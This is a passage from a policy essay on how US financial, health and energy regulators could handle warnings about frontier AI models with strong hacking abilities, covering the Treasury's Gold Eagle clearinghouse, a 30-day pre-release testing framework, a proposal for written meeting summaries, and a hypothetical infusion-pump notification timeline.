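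Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, went further and saw no need for the government to step in. He pointed out that Congress had already given this kind of work to CISA, and thought the government should restore the agency's staff and partnerships. Stamos is probably right that the clearinghouse belongs at CISA. Software maintainers have worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center for years, and the Treasury has no comparable relationships with them. But there is a good case for some public role, because private projects can't replace the government's knowledge of foreign hackers.

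Moussouris also wanted the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, so that people could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. A useful baseline would be the time it takes to patch a reported flaw, and then the time it takes a sample of, say, community banks and rural hospitals to install the patch.

### Would a bank tell the Treasury about its own flaws?

Reporting to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary, and legal risk may discourage banks from doing it. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that sharing vulnerabilities with the clearinghouse could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse and also houses the OCC, which supervises national banks.

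Suppose a bank finds a serious flaw in a component it has used for years, and its records show that an employee first raised the problem 90 days ago. Reporting the flaw would help every other bank that uses the component, but it could also lead an examiner to ask what the bank did during those 90 days. The bank's lawyers might reasonably advise it to fix the flaw without reporting it.

The electricity industry has a partial solution: NERC keeps its information-sharing centre separate from its enforcement staff. The Treasury could similarly promise in writing that bank examiners would not see individual reports or use them as evidence. Supervisors would lose some information, but banks would never have reported much of it if they feared the consequences.

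The other protection is the 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again for a few days early in 2026. A senior White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a temporary extension runs until 11 December and that banks, utilities and other industries want the law extended until 2035.

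Renewing the law would help but might not bring companies back. CISA's automated service for exchanging signs of attacks has 87 participants from outside the federal government, down from 252 in 2020, according to Global Finance. Participation was already low in 2023 and 2024, before the law first lapsed, so something other than the lapse had put companies off.

They may also worry about theft. Moussouris calls a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". In late November an intruder broke into some of the systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, another Treasury bureau. VINCE runs at Carnegie Mellon, so this break-in does not show that Gold Eagle's reports were at risk, but it may have made banks less willing to send the Treasury sensitive information. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the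 heads of three banking agencies and the Fed's vice chair for supervision assured a House committee on 1 December that they were protecting their own systems. Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, was sceptical.

Even if Gold Eagle solved all these problems, it would share information about flaws, not about what new models can do. If a new model were very good at breaking into medical equipment, there would be nothing to enter in VINCE until it had found a flaw in a specific machine, even though hospitals would benefit from a few weeks to prepare.

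### Thirty days with an unreleased model

Another section of the same executive order could provide those weeks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing unreleased models. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA would decide, using a classified set of tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, some of whom they would choose together.

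This would be a real improvement on April, when the meeting with bank chiefs was held on the day of the announcement. Anthropic has promised to offer early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". But "up to 30 days" could mean two days, developers can decline to take part, and this section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

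The order also leaves most sector regulators dependent on other agencies to include them. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, with advice from the White House and NIST, which houses the federal AI testers. Other agencies can join "as appropriate". The order does not name the health or energy department, even though it directs CISA to help rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rural hospital might therefore receive a powerful tool for finding flaws before any health official has considered which flaws would endanger patients.

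If the NSA's test results are classified, a regulator may also be unable to tell a hospital why it has to hurry. Regulators can still give useful advice, as British ones did about encryption in December, but it helps if firms already know what the advice means. A regulator could agree with hospitals in advance that a certain message means "disconnect whatever you can do without for the next month", and then send it without explaining why.

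### Shah's proposal for written records

In Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ovais Rehman Shah proposes a formal procedure for meetings like the one at the Treasury in April. Shah worries that a court may later have to determine the legal consequences of such a meeting without knowing what officials said. Three areas of law could be involved if one of the banks suffered a serious breach.

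The first is the duty of company directors. Under Delaware case law, directors must make a good-faith effort to maintain a system for reporting the company's most serious risks to the board, and they must act on clear warning signs. If they persistently fail to do so, shareholders can sue them personally. A warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair looks like such a sign, but whether a board responded adequately depends on what the warning was.

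Another is disclosure to investors. Since 2023 the SEC has required public companies to disclose material cybersecurity risks and explain how their boards oversee them. After a private briefing, a bank's lawyers have to decide whether its existing disclosures are still accurate. Without a written summary, they have to rely on the chief executive's memory, and if investors sue, the bank will struggle to show that it considered the question properly.

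Shah's third argument concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies whose security is unreasonable given what they know, including what they learn from an official warning. This is the weakest of the three arguments for the April meeting because the FTC Act exempts banks. It would work better for a software supplier or another company that the FTC regulates. Shah also mentions private plaintiffs, who might borrow the same standard.

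Such a dispute could easily arise if one chief executive remembered Bessent and Powell asking banks to patch faster and another remembered only a suggestion to monitor AI. If both banks were attacked a year later, the first would look negligent for doing too little, while the second could say it had done what officials asked.

Shah wants the Treasury, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC, together with CISA, to issue joint guidance. They could do this through a statement or supervisory letter, without the long process of making a rule. It would have four elements:

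1. Conditions for calling a meeting. Officials would need a credible technical assessment that a model was materially better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it had worked on software the firms actually use, and a judgement that their ordinary channels were inadequate. They could still call a meeting in other circumstances.
2. A list of participants. The chief executives of systemically important banks and other financial institutions would have to attend in person, along with those of major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies considered exposed.
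3. A written summary. The agencies would send it to the participants by a set deadline and keep it confidential.
4. Follow-up. Each organisation would give the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response, and take the warning into account in its next cyber risk assessment.

Shah considers the objection that supervisors have good reasons to avoid keeping written records. Courts can order agencies to hand them over, firms can treat them as precedents, and officials find it harder to change their minds after writing something down. Officials who expect their words to be used in a lawsuit may also say less, which would be a problem in an emergency.

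Shah replies that the agencies had already lost much of this freedom by holding the meeting. The banks' lawyers were working out what officials had asked for, and the agencies could not see or correct their conclusions. This is a good reply, particularly since the proposal asks only for a summary. Officials could still speak openly in the room if they also provided a page listing what they knew and what they wanted banks to do.

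Shah's proposal relies on the legal privilege for bank examinations to keep the summary confidential, but that privilege was developed for banks and their supervisors, and a power company would probably need another protection. The proposal also gives no role to an AI-specific institution, although its first condition is a technical assessment of a model. If the government's AI testers did not provide that assessment, officials would have to rely on the developer's own claims, as they largely did in April.

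The most important omission is small firms, such as regional banks and local hospitals, which would not attend the meeting or get the confidential summary. The agencies could fix this by publishing a second version of the summary on the same day, with the recommended measures but without the sensitive details.

### One AI body or many sector regulators?

An alternative is to give most of the work to a single AI institution. It would have the expertise to judge whether a model was dangerous, and developers would have one place to send their test results. If a developer had to brief a dozen regulators separately, most would lack the staff to check its claims, and each briefing would increase the risk of a leak. Regulators in several countries relied on one British team's tests of Mythos, so in practice the system already has something close to a central source of evidence.

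A central body can also have legal powers over developers that no health or energy regulator has. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* argues that the EU's AI Act covers risks including hacking, and applies to models planned for the European market as early as pre-training, the first large training run. The UK has no equivalent, and its AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer cooperates.

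But access to developers will become less valuable as similar models spread. According to a policy paper published by the Council of the EU, the best capabilities will become increasingly accessible, including to criminals, as open-source models improve. Regulators can test a downloadable model without the developer's permission, but knowledge of what it could do to a particular hospital or power plant will still be scarce.

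Sector regulators are much closer to having this knowledge. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that warnings about the Fed's payment systems contributed to the Treasury secretary's concern about AI. An AI tester can establish that a model can take over a simulated network, but only someone who knows payments can work out which computer has to fail, and for how many hours, before companies can't pay wages. Sector regulators also know whom to call at each firm, and many of them can require an answer.

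Not all sector regulators use these advantages. Financial supervisors wrote to thousands of firms about frontier AI in 2026, but there is almost no public record of American energy and health regulators responding. A central body could at least make sure that someone in each sector received the warning, and later ask what they did about it.

Members of Congress introduced bills in late 2026 that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. This account does not compare the bills' provisions on sector regulators, which are the most relevant part for a hospital or utility. Even a regulator with excellent testers could be useless to a hospital if nobody had to pass on their findings. The law would need to specify who must receive a dangerous test result and how soon. It would also need to let the AI regulator share a developer's confidential information with other regulators, such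 as bank examiners. Finally, it would need to establish who decides when one agency wants to warn firms and another wants to keep the discovery secret.

### From a laboratory test to a hospital ward

A hypothetical case shows how sector regulators and AI institutions could work together. An American AI developer is testing an unreleased model and finds that, without expert help, it can take control of the server that sends dose settings to a common type of infusion pump. The developer thinks the model could also take control of other hospital equipment. The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners in 30 days.

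The deadlines in the table are suggestions, and no current law sets them.

| Day | Who tells whom | Message | The link today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer to the pump's manufacturer | Details of the flaw | Common practice |
| 1 | Developer to the government's AI testers | The model's new ability and planned release date | Voluntary |
| 4 | AI testers to CISA, the FDA and the health department | Confirmation of the test result | Possible, but no health agency has a guaranteed place |
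| 7 | Manufacturer to the FDA | List of affected pumps and a temporary protection | The FDA regulates the manufacturer |
| 8 | Health department and Health-ISAC to hospitals | The temporary protection, without details of the flaw | Health-ISAC can warn hospitals but not instruct them |
| 10 | Hospitals to the health department | Confirmation that they have protected the pumps | No clear procedure |
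| 28 | Manufacturer to hospitals | A tested patch | Depends on the manufacturer |

The hospital can protect itself temporarily by disconnecting the server, but nurses then have to enter doses by hand, which is slower and makes mistakes more likely. If the hospital needs three weeks to patch all its pumps, it finishes on day 49, 19 days after the developer's partners receive the model. The FDA could use this estimate to ask the developer for a short delay, but could not order one.

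The chain is most likely to fail on day 1, because the developer has good reasons to tell the manufacturer about the flaw but can choose whether to tell the government about the model's wider ability. Even New York's new law mainly requires developers to report incidents and summaries of internal risks, and this test might not qualify as either. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 29 days after documenting it. If this developer sent its first message on day 29 and everyone else kept to the same intervals, hospitals would hear about the temporary protection on day 36, six days after the partners got the model.

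The next weak point is day 4, when officials who receive the test result might think to contact the Treasury and CISA, because the executive order names them, but take another week to find the right person at the FDA. The government could prevent this with a simple list of contacts for each sector, including someone who can read classified material and someone who answers the phone at weekends. Australia's experience with a public mailbox that staff checked once a day suggests that such basic arrangements can be overlooked.

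The last failure in the process comes on day 10, because neither the FDA nor Health-ISAC can check whether a hospital with two technology staff has disconnected the server. To find out, the health department would need to send hospitals a short list of questions and have someone call those that didn't reply.

Electric utilities might take longer to install a patch, but their responses would be easier to track. Suppose the flaw is in a controller used in power plants. The energy department is no more certain than the health department to hear about the test result, and a plant may be unable to install a patch until its next planned shutdown, perhaps eight months away. However, NERC could send a Level 2 alert to the utilities on its lists, which would have to report back. NERC would then know which plants were relying on a temporary protection, and could ask them again before the model went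 on general sale.
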